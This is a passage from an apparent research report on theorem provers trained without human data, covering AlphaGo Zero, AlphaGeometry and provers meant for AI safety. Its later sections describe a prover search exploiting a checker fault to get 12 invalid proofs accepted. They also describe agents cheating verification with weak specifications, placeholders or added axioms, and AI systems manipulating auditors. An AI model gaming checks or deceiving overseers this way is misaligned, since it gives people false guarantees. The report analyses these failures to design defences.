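The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε, the fraction of training theorems the prover fails to learn, is less than 1/(2κ²). With κ = 2, the limit is 12.5%. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε is 12.5% or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee any growth.

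Exponential growth is compatible with Bailey and colleagues' flattening curve. The theory is about the number of theorems the prover can prove, including endless trivial variants, while the curve shows how many problems on a fixed list have been solved. A system could satisfy the theory and still make no progress on problems that anyone cares about.

### Measuring diversity

Chen and Li address this by also counting theorems within a few links of one the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems all come from the same area and the other's come from two areas, the second prover has more new theorems within a few links.

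Their measure of diversity starts from a randomly chosen training theorem and takes τ random steps along the links. If q(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the probability of being there after a very long walk, then

diversity = 1 / Σ q(x)²/π(x),

where the sum covers every theorem. Suppose there are 100 theorems and a very long walk is equally likely to end at any of them. If the short walk is equally likely to end at any of ten theorems and never reaches the others, the diversity is 0.1. If it spreads evenly over 50, the diversity is 0.5. The maximum is 1.

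An improved conjecturer would choose each new theorem to make this measure as large as possible, which favours links between areas over links within them. In an idealized graph of tightly connected clusters, each containing M theorems and linked to r other clusters, this method improves Chen and Li's bound on the time to explore the graph by a factor proportional to M/r². If each cluster has 1,000 theorems and links to five others, M/r² is 40. Chen and Li don't test the method on a prover.

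### Which assumptions an isolated prover might fail

Nothing in the theory requires human knowledge, but some of its assumptions are probably easier to meet with a language model.

The first should cause little trouble. Both Minimo and the prover by Ota and colleagues get their first proofs from failed or random searches, and the theory doesn't require the first theorems to be interesting.

The second is harder because an isolated prover must learn nearly all of its practice theorems reliably, and a network without pretraining may need many more examples to do so. GPT-f learned less from the same proofs when it was not pretrained, though self-play could supply more proofs.

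The greatest difficulty is probably getting the conjecturer to find linked theorems. A language model can often rewrite a theorem so that the result is still true and about as hard to prove. A program that changes symbols at random can't do this reliably. Replacing + with × in a + b = b + a gives another true statement, but replacing it with − gives a false one. Some changes, such as replacing a variable with a longer expression, always preserve truth, but they mostly produce special cases of theorems the prover already has.

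Safe changes like these also cast doubt on the last assumption, because they may never lead beyond one small area. Chen and Li note that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated rather than deeper. A system that can't define new concepts is even more confined. It might produce endless theorems about addition without ever producing a statement that people would recognize as being about prime numbers.

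The theory also leaves out one way an isolated system could keep growing, which is by combining theorems. In the theory, the conjecturer starts from a single theorem each time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to get "X implies Z". Chen and Li list this as a limitation. It matters especially for Ota and colleagues' prover, which gets every theorem beyond its axioms by combining earlier statements. Such a prover might keep growing even if it didn't meet the theory's conditions, but no one has yet worked out when it would.

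## What board games and olympiad geometry show about learning without human data

In Go, a program that learned only by playing against itself took just days to overtake the programs that had learned from people. Whether theorem provers could do the same depends on how closely theorem proving resembles Go. The nearest case within mathematics is olympiad geometry, where a prover trained without human text or proofs reached the level of strong human contestants in 2024.

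### How AlphaGo Zero overtook programs trained on human games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in games between people, then improved by playing itself. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) removed the human games from training and started from random play.

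The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program plays out 1,600 short simulations, mostly of moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The moves the search visits most are usually much better than the network's first guesses, so the network trains to match them. For one position, training reduces the quantity

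l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

- z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z.
- πₐ is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move.
- The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 60% of the search's visits go to that move. Training pushes the network's probability towards 60%. The next search then starts from a better guess and can find something even better.

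To measure how much human games helped, the researchers trained an identical network to predict experts' moves. It predicted a record 60.4% of them correctly and at first played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting human moves. The self-taught program surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

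This run took 4.9 million games, or roughly 1.6 trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and took 29 million games. Its final version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Master is the more useful opponent for comparing provers, because it used the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games before self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, was stronger. On HOList, by contrast, the prover that learned from both human proofs and its own finished 3.6 points ahead of the one that learned only from its own. The human games may not explain why AlphaGo Master was weaker, since it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, and either could have held it back.

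Anyone who had stopped the experiment after the first few hours of training would have concluded that learning from human games worked better.

### Chess, and what it cost

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. Its main chess opponent was Stockfish, a champion program whose evaluation rules people had refined over many years. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it was choosing far better which positions to examine.

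Throughout those four hours, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips were generating games. Each chip can do at most 92 trillion simple operations per second. At that speed, the full nine-hour chess run comes to 1.5 × 10²² operations and the 13-day Go run to 5.2 × 10²³. These totals are upper limits, because the operations are low-precision and the chips can't always have run at top speed.

By the same generous calculation, AlphaZero would have used up DeepHOL Zero's 40 chip-days in about 16 minutes. No isolated prover has had nearly as much training as self-play needed to overtake the competition in chess, let alone in Go. Their weak record is therefore little evidence of whether they would have overtaken their own competitors with that much training.

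But compute alone does not guarantee a strong prover. HyperTree Proof Search used about twice as much compute as AlphaZero's chess run and started from human text and proofs, but it solved only 41% of miniF2F.

### StarCraft, where DeepMind kept the human data

DeepMind's next big game was StarCraft II, in which players build and command armies in real time without seeing the whole map. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes AlphaStar, the 2019 program, as able to beat the world's best players. But AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. It then played against versions of itself, and its training kept rewarding it for staying close to human strategies. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a version that reached the same level starting from random play.

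One likely reason is that a StarCraft player can choose from a huge number of commands at every moment, and a sensible strategy takes thousands of them in a reasonable order. Random play almost never produces such a sequence. A prover that has never seen a long proof is in much the same position as a player who has never seen a good game.

So success in Go and chess doesn't show that self-play can replace human data in every game. Whether it can do so in theorem proving depends on which properties of a game make this possible and whether theorem proving has them.

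### Which properties theorem proving shares with Go

Every game of Go begins on the same empty board, and the whole task is to play well from there. Practising is therefore just a matter of playing more games. A prover also needs statements to prove, which a person or program has to choose. DeepMind supplied AlphaProof with 80 million machine-translated statements, while Minimo tries to meet this need by making up its own.

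A Go program that plays itself also has an opponent exactly as strong as it is. The opponent improves when the program does, so the result stays in doubt as both get stronger. The result of an even contest carries one bit of information, the most that a win-or-loss result can carry on average. The attempts in STP that succeeded about once in 19,000 carried less than a thousandth of a bit each. A fixed library of theorems, such as HOL Light's, doesn't get harder as the prover improves. It has easy and hard theorems, and once a prover has solved the easy ones, it learns little from the rest. A conjecturer is meant to match the difficulty of its conjectures to the prover's strength, but the last section's experiments show how easily this goes wrong.

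The number of moves differs even more. In Go a player has at most 362 choices, the 361 points of the board and a pass. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first version of the AlphaZero paper, lists this simple set of moves among the features that may make Go easy for a neural network. DeepHOL Zero has hundreds of thousands of choices at each goal, and in Lean a step can contain any expression at all. Moves are also slower in theorem proving. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, while a single tactic in HOL Light can take half a second. Better engineering and more processors can reduce the delay, and the infinite choice is partly a matter of design, since Peano's menus of moves are finite.

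The hardest difference to remove is that every game of Go has a result. Silver and colleagues ensured this by ending games after 722 moves and using a scoring rule that works on any final position, since the rules people normally use can be unclear when play stops early. Even two random players therefore produce a winner and a loser. The search also gives the network better moves to imitate at every turn, including in lost games. A prover that imitates only its finished proofs learns nothing from failed attempts, and early in training nearly all attempts fail.

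Hindsight relabelling and AlphaProof's practice at disproving false statements, both described earlier, only partly make up for not getting a result from every attempt. A failed search may derive only worthless statements, and a true statement that is too hard yields neither a proof nor a disproof.

Theorem proving is like Go, and unlike StarCraft, in that nothing is hidden and a prover can try a step, see exactly what follows and take it back. This makes a search like AlphaZero's possible, and both AlphaProof and NanoProof use one.

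### The proof checker as referee

People who expect self-play to work in mathematics often argue that a proof checker can judge a proof as exactly as the rules of Go determine who won a game. Poesia and colleagues describe formal mathematics as a game whose rules are a small set of axioms, and they modeled Minimo on AlphaZero.

The reply is right that having such a referee is important. Most tasks that language models do have none, and a system trained on people's ratings can learn to please the raters instead of doing the task well. A prover trained against a sound checker can't earn a reward for a bad argument. It also isn't limited by the skill of its teachers. Silver and colleagues warned that human data may limit a Go program's performance, and the same could be true of a prover that only imitates people.

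An exact checker such as Lean keeps a prover from learning false mathematics, but it doesn't remedy the shortage of successful attempts. Nor does it help the prover choose what to attempt, since Lean will certify the ten-thousandth variation on a + 0 = a as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How AlphaGeometry learned from random diagrams

Olympiad geometry is one part of mathematics where a program could get around both problems. For example, a standard proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. The skill lies in thinking of D, because the rest is routine once D is in the diagram.

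DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) divides the work between a deduction engine and a neural network. The engine, an ordinary program, applies fixed rules to the diagram until it finds no new facts. If the goal isn't among those facts, the network proposes another point and the engine runs again.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, explain where the training data comes from:

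1. A program draws a random diagram.
2. The engine derives everything it can.
3. For each fact, the program traces the proof backwards to find the points and steps it used.
4. Any point that the proof needs but the theorem doesn't mention becomes an example of a useful addition.

If a diagram contained A, B, C and D as above, the engine would find that the two angles are equal, and the program would detect that stating this doesn't require D. It would then have a theorem and a proof from which to learn about adding midpoints. This is hindsight relabelling again, except that the program never sets a goal. AlphaGeometry trained on about 100 million theorems, whereas Minimo attempted 1,000 conjectures in each of its domains.

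AlphaGeometry fits the definition of a knowledge-isolated prover because its network started from random weights and learned a small artificial language of geometric facts. None of its training data was built from human problems, but people wrote the engine's rules and translated the test problems into its language by hand.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. The average silver medallist would solve 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. No prover trained from scratch has a comparable result in any broader area of mathematics.

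### Random start against pretrained start

AlphaGeometry's successor competed alongside AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad as a separate geometry system. It solved its problem there within 30 seconds by adding one point, the foot of a perpendicular from a corner of the triangle to a line through the centre of the inscribed circle. It trained on about 300 million theorems and can use several networks at once. While building it, Chervonyi and colleagues ran a test that nobody appears to have run for a modern Lean prover. They took two networks of about 3.3 billion parameters, one with random weights and one that Google had already trained on mathematical text, and trained both on the same synthetic geometry.

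The pretrained network began with a lower prediction loss. After 200 billion tokens, the two networks had the same loss, and they performed equally well on 50 Olympiad problems. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training each network on the geometry data took at most 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about ten times NanoProof's total.

The original GPT-f gained 11 points from pretraining, but it had only about three million proof steps to learn from. The geometry result is consistent with the idea that text mainly makes up for a shortage of formal data. A more mundane explanation is that the network only has to suggest points at test time, and pretraining on text about algebra or calculus may never have helped much with that.

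The test could also easily have missed an advantage of one or two problems. The new engine solves 16 of the 50 problems without any network, and six can't be stated in its language, so the networks could differ on only 28.

Pretraining did help in a smaller way. The two kinds of network suggested slightly different points, and a search that combined them solved more problems. The full system solved 42 of the 50 this way, so it is not an isolated prover. A version that kept the original AlphaGeometry's setup solved 38. Elsewhere in the paper, that setup means training from scratch in the artificial language, so 38 is probably close to what the improved system can do in isolation.

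Search mattered more than the choice of starting weights. Of the 26 problems that the system solved by adding points, the network solved two when it gave only its best suggestion and nine when it gave 32 varied suggestions. The full search solved all 26. AlphaGo Zero also depended on search. Its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A player with a 200-point lead wins three games in four.

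### Solvers with no network, and language-model agents

The table compares these systems with others on all the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which come to 50 after some are split, and on the older set of 30.

| Solver | What it learned from | Of 50 | Of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | nothing | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine | nothing | 16 | 15 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | nothing | – | 21 |
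| AlphaGeometry | 100 million synthetic theorems | 27 | 25 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry | the same | – | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | – | 40.9 | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 300 million synthetic theorems, and text for some networks | 42 | 30 |
| SeedGeometry | 230 million examples | 43 | – |
| InternGeometry | a general language model's training, and 13,000 examples | 44 | – |

Wu's method, from the 1970s and 1980s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check that the conclusion follows. Combined with the engine, it solved 21 of the 30 problems without any machine learning, more than the average bronze medallist's 19.3. Reaching Olympiad level in geometry is therefore weaker evidence for machine learning than it sounds. Learning still helped a good deal, since AlphaGeometry's network let its engine solve 11 more problems than it could alone.

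InternGeometry, from *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes the opposite approach. It is a 32-billion-parameter language model that works on a problem in up to 200 steps, with up to 256 attempts. It used about 1/23,000 as many geometry examples as AlphaGeometry 2 and solved two more problems.

In geometry, then, starting with a language model seems to greatly reduce the number of examples needed to reach nearly the same score, though not the total training, because the model had already read a vast amount of text. The scores may be so close partly because the test is running out of unsolved problems, as miniF2F did.

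General models have caught up quickly. In an early 2025 comparison by Chervonyi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 problems. By the summer of 2026, as described earlier, general models were solving whole Olympiad papers.

### Why the same recipe is harder elsewhere

AlphaGeometry's method needs an engine that can derive everything of interest from a diagram and then stop. This works in geometry because a diagram has finitely many points, and the engine derives only a few kinds of fact about them, such as equal angles, equal ratios and points on a common circle. The engine finds everything its rules can derive, but those rules leave out techniques such as inversion and projective geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues give these gaps as the reason the system failed to solve two problems.

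In arithmetic the same procedure would never finish, and nearly everything it derived would be useless.

AlphaGeometry's language is also too narrow to express most of Mathlib's theorems. The original version had nine kinds of statement, which were enough for 66% of Olympiad geometry problems, and the extended version covers 88%. The problems it still can't express include those about inequalities, solid geometry and arbitrary numbers of points, all of which are common in the rest of mathematics.

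In geometry, a program can also test whether a statement is true with little computation, by drawing the diagram with actual coordinates and measuring it. It can therefore identify which facts hold before it can prove them. AlphaGeometry 2 gives its network a list of such facts as hints. In arithmetic, a program can test a statement on small numbers, as Gauthier and Urban's system does. A statement about infinite groups or continuous functions often has nothing a program can measure.

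Perhaps the most important difference is that random diagrams make good practice for geometry. An Olympiad geometry problem has about a dozen points with some lines and circles, and so does a random diagram. A random statement from the rest of mathematics doesn't resemble the theorems people want proved. Geometry is therefore good evidence that a prover can do without human text when it has plenty of relevant theorems, but it doesn't show whether an isolated system could produce enough of them for number theory.

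### The case for experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI has gone far by imitating human data, and that the next generation will become superhuman by learning mainly from its own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards that both programs use.

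There is a strong case for this view in theorem proving. Human proofs are scarce, and they record how people think, which may not be the best way to find a proof. A prover learning from experience can always make another attempt, and the checker will always judge it correctly. In Go, the early lead from human games disappeared within a day, and the program that started from them lost to the one that didn't. In geometry, the lead from pretraining also faded as training went on. On this view, isolated provers are behind because almost nobody has paid to train them, and an early advantage from text is what we should expect at their budgets.

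Silver and Sutton's own example from mathematics fits the argument less well. Their case builds on AlphaProof, according to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025). Most of what AlphaProof learned about proving came from its own attempts, but it had first learned from human text and proofs, and a language model had supplied nearly all of its problems. AlphaProof therefore supports Silver and Sutton's prediction that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, but it isn't evidence that they can learn exclusively from experience, as a knowledge-isolated prover would have to.

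Both men have since left to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer building "superlearners". Junhyuk Oh, who leads its reinforcement learning, also led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, the game program that did need human data.

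Sutton started Oak Lab in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and the lab's co-founder, Khurram Javed, called synthetic data "a big mistake". They argued that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself.

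This objection is much weaker in mathematics. AlphaGeometry's theorems are synthetic but true, and a proof assistant applies the rules of logic themselves, not a simplified model of them. Sutton's point may still apply to the choice of theorems, since random theorems can be a poor guide to the ones that matter.

Neither company is known to be building a theorem prover, but either could easily afford to give an isolated prover the compute that such provers have never had.

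### The case for human text

Christian Szegedy helped build DeepHOL Zero, so he knew firsthand what a prover could learn without human proofs. Yet in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he recommended teaching machines to read mathematics written by people.

Szegedy's draft of July 2019 lists three difficulties for a system that works only with formal statements. The system needs a wide range of such statements for training and testing, but people have formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. If it invents its own definitions instead, it will produce alien mathematics that is very hard to decipher. Finally, somebody has to formalize the subject by hand for every new application.

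Szegedy accepts that a system might manage without human text if somebody could define what makes a statement interesting and the system could search for such statements. But nobody knows how to guide a search towards interesting theorems. Opinions also change, so a result that excited people a century ago may look trivial today, and it can take decades to find out whether a field has applications. On this argument, the safest choice is to train on all the mathematics that people have already found worth doing, most of which is in ordinary language.

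Later work mostly points to the same difficulty. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al.) describes a vast space of possible definitions and conjectures in which most paths lead to trivial or dull mathematics. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning when the conjecturer had no human-derived targets. The leading provers are also built in line with Szegedy's advice. AlphaProof uses autoformalization on a huge scale to translate problems, and most other leading provers start from language models trained on human text.

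The popularity of this route shows that human text works and is convenient, but not that it is necessary, since hardly anyone has tried the alternative with a comparable budget. Gangloff's simple model for picking out Mathlib's main results suggests that the human contribution to choosing theorems could be small. A supporter of learning from experience could add that a system might learn taste from rewards, by favouring the concepts and lemmas that later help it solve hard problems, as Kasriel and colleagues tried on a small scale with Minimo.

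Szegedy's argument is about finding things worth proving, and the evidence from Go and geometry is about getting good at a task that people have already defined, so both can be right. A system that had to build mathematics from the axioms would face Szegedy's problem in full. The problem would be much smaller for a prover that started from random weights but received the statements of a large formal library without their proofs, as DeepHOL Zero did, because the people who wrote the library have already made most of the choices about what to prove.

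## What the gap means for provers meant to make AI safe

Some AI safety researchers would accept a weaker prover if it knew nothing about people. They want proofs that a program or another AI system is safe, and they want them from a source with little means to deceive or manipulate anyone. Whether the weaker prover is worth accepting depends on how much protection this ignorance adds once a proof assistant checks every proof, and on how much of the work such a prover could do.

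### The case for isolation

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Garrabrant and Kumar, 2019) calls for more research on advanced AI that doesn't model people. It uses "human model" to mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates what people prefer, approve of or do.

One of Garrabrant and Kumar's arguments is that an audit is less reliable when the AI system knows about its auditors. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and experts inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. But a system that also knows what experts approve of may have found a design that only looks good. Garrabrant and Kumar compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject, which makes the score a worse measure of what the student knows.

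They also worry that bugs can make a system behave in ways nobody intended. The worst outcomes depend on knowledge of people, because a system with a good model of human psychology would find it much easier to hide its activity or manipulate its operators. If a system ends up pursuing the wrong goal, it is also better for that goal to be something abstract, like solving puzzles, than a garbled version of human preferences.

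Garrabrant and Kumar, who give theorem proving as one example, concede that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. A superhuman prover that contains nobody's values doesn't by itself lead to a better future.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a framework with three parts: a safety specification that defines acceptable behaviour, a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a verifier that supplies a proof of safety or a bound on the risk of failure. To make such proofs practical to produce, they suggest training an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would never practise acting in the world, and it would learn to communicate with people only about mathematics.

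This agent would learn from mathematics and computer science written in ordinary language, so it would not be knowledge-isolated. Much as Szegedy recommended in 2020, language models would translate that literature into formal statements, which would make the agent more like AlphaProof than DeepHOL Zero.

A stricter design, called a provability oracle, also limits the output. People choose a statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of set theory. A checker reports only whether the proof is valid, and the operators then destroy the checker without looking at the proof. The usual objection is that this would be safe but useless, because researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need. Thinking of the right statement is most of the work. An AI that could suggest statements would regain a way to influence people.

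### The case for using the strongest prover

If a sound checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true no matter who or what wrote the proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model makes up nonsense, no harm is done, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

Dalrymple and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote to their own proposal, saying that people need to understand only the short checking program, not the proof. On this view, restricting what the prover knows is an extra precaution rather than a necessity.

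Isolation also has definite drawbacks. Isolated provers may trail those built on language models by as much as 80 points on miniF2F, and a safety property offers no protection if nobody can prove it. People can also read a language-model-based prover's English reasoning for signs of trouble, which they couldn't do with a system that had never learned a human language.

The provability oracle's narrow output doesn't require isolation either. If people see only the checker's verdict, the prover can't use a proof to persuade them, however much it knows about psychology. Isolation would still help if the prover could reach people or other computers during its search, but its operators can also restrict that access directly.

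This argument is convincing as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is the one people need. Both conditions can fail.

### Twelve proofs that should have failed

Checking failed for NanoProof when its search interface, the Lean REPL, skipped Lean's kernel and accepted the 12 invalid proofs mentioned earlier. Kripner and Straka found all of them on problems in the validation half of miniF2F. If each was for a different problem, they would have added almost five percentage points to the score.

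One of these problems is to prove that, for the function f(x) = 5x − 12, x = 47/24 if f(x + 1) = f⁻¹(x). Solving 5(x + 1) − 12 = (x + 12)/5 proves this. NanoProof's proof doesn't solve the equation. It assumes that x has some other value, rearranges a few facts and leaves a blank unfilled. Lean rejects the complete file because of this blank, but the interface treated the problem as solved.

This required no intent to cheat and no general knowledge. A search tries many tactics and keeps those the interface accepts, so it can keep a tactic that works only because of a fault in the interface. A prover that trains on its accepted proofs may then learn to exploit the fault more often. Isolation does not protect against this, and a stronger isolated prover would probably find more faults.

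Isolation might affect which false theorems get through. An isolated prover would exploit faults in the checking wherever they helped, while a system that understood what the proofs were for could choose to exploit them only where a false theorem would matter. Either way, anyone who relied on the proof would have a false guarantee, and the remedy is better checking.

The interface's developers released a fix in April 2025 that has the kernel check the entire partial proof after every tactic. This stopped the false acceptances but caused valid proofs to fail if they split into branches, because when one branch was checked, the other counted as unfinished. Kripner and Straka instead have the kernel check only what each tactic adds, so checking a proof twice as long takes about twice the work rather than four times.

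Garrabrant and Kumar's argument about audits applies here, with the checker in place of the human expert. A prover that trains against one checker may learn that checker's weaknesses, so a separate checker should check the final proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach. Its system, EasyProver, searches with one Lean service and then submits the finished proof to a separate program, Lean Comparator.

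Even a sound proof covers only part of a running program. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in parts of the program that the proofs didn't cover. According to kirancodes.me, the blog of the person who ran the test, one was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use.

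### Who writes the theorem

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

If the same AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can easily succeed by writing a weak specification. Ganguly and colleagues list other ways for an agent to cheat, such as leaving a placeholder in the proof or adding a convenient axiom. EasyProver prevents all of these. It locks the file up to and including the theorem's statement, so the agent can change only the proof. Lean Comparator allows only approved axioms. In the group's own test set, a different agent writes the statements before the prover sees them.

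Rao and colleagues take similar precautions in HOL Light. They compare the list of axioms before and after each proof and check that each submission is a single valid expression, since a malformed one might run extra commands.

These measures ensure that the prover proves the statement it was given, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the right one. Garrabrant and Kumar's worry about human models therefore still fully applies, since a system that has learned what reviewers find convincing could write a specification that looks right but isn't. Isolation would be most valuable for specifications, but an isolated prover can't write the specification instead, because deciding what a program should do requires knowing what the program is for. Isolation is possible for proofs, though a good checker makes it mostly unnecessary there.

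People who verify software for a living also see specifications as the harder problem now. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalized one of Anthropic's software packages and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they write, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, works in this field and benefits if experts are still needed. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

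### What it takes to verify real software

In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed how far language models had come in this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

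EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it also depends on how well the model matches a real machine.

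OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the researchers automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant. A program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction.

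An isolated prover could in principle attempt proofs like these. People had already written the tests, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. The proofs concern machine instructions, which a prover can learn without reading any prose. People also knew in advance which theorems they wanted proved, which weakens the objection that a provability oracle would be useless. An oracle could have given the main result as 239 yes-or-no answers instead of 180 million lines of proof.

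Other parts of the project required more knowledge. Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A good fix has to preserve what the library is meant to do, and a no-crash proof doesn't check this, since a program can avoid crashing by exiting immediately. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. Someone first had to translate the standard from English into a formal statement.

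Benchmark results give similar evidence of how strong a prover must be. EasyProver uses the general model Claude Fable 5 with no extra training. It resolved 597 of the 600 problems in NTP4VC, which come from real systems code, and all 189 tasks in VERINA, a test of verified programming. Ganguly and colleagues count a problem as resolved if the system proves or refutes the statement.

To get harder problems, the researchers had an agent write Rust solutions to 2,356 exercises from LeetCode, a programming site. They translated the solutions into Lean and kept the 2,045 that passed every test and gave the same outputs in both languages. Another agent wrote statements about these programs. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, with up to 30 minutes for each. Some of the others may be false, because the researchers also asked for statements meant to fail.

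These proofs are hard partly because computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space. A program that averages two billion and three billion by adding them and then dividing by two will fail if it uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, because the sum is too large to fit, even though the average would. A proof has to rule out such failures at every step, even where they make no difference to the mathematics.

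Nobody appears to have tested an isolated prover on any of these tasks. Current ones would probably do very badly, but software might be better for training them than general mathematics. Ganguly and colleagues note that small edits to a working program produce plausible but incorrect versions, which can serve as new problems. A simple program could make such edits and generate problems about whether each version can crash, or whether it always gives the same output as the original. This would supply many relevant statements without a language model, much as random diagrams did in geometry.

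### Separating proofs from knowledge of the world

Some verification projects already divide the work in a way that would suit an isolated prover. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, people review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties to prove. AI agents write the proofs and intermediate properties, and ordinary software checks the proofs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) take their targets from existing libraries of formal specifications and use Aristotle and Aleph to complete the proofs. A strong enough isolated prover could replace Aristotle or Aleph without changing what the proofs guarantee.

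This works well for cryptography because the standards are precise and the proofs can ignore much of the world. It also works for some simple physical devices, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. An isolated prover could show that the machine's software blocks every sequence on a list, but biologists would have to write the list.

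An AI system that gives advice is much harder to verify. A formal rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what might happen after someone followed the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to learn from observation.

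Errors in the world model limit what a proof can guarantee. In a simple example from the same paper, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps. If a proof shows that a system is safe in the model, its chance of being safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this guarantees only about 37%. Reducing ε to 0.001% raises the guarantee to 99%. A better prover can't reduce ε, because that takes better knowledge of the world.

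### Middle courses

A developer could give up some isolation to get a stronger prover. Garrabrant and Kumar argue that AI systems should either model people very well or not model them at all, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea. But partial isolation is less worrying in a prover than in most AI systems, because a checker still tests every result.

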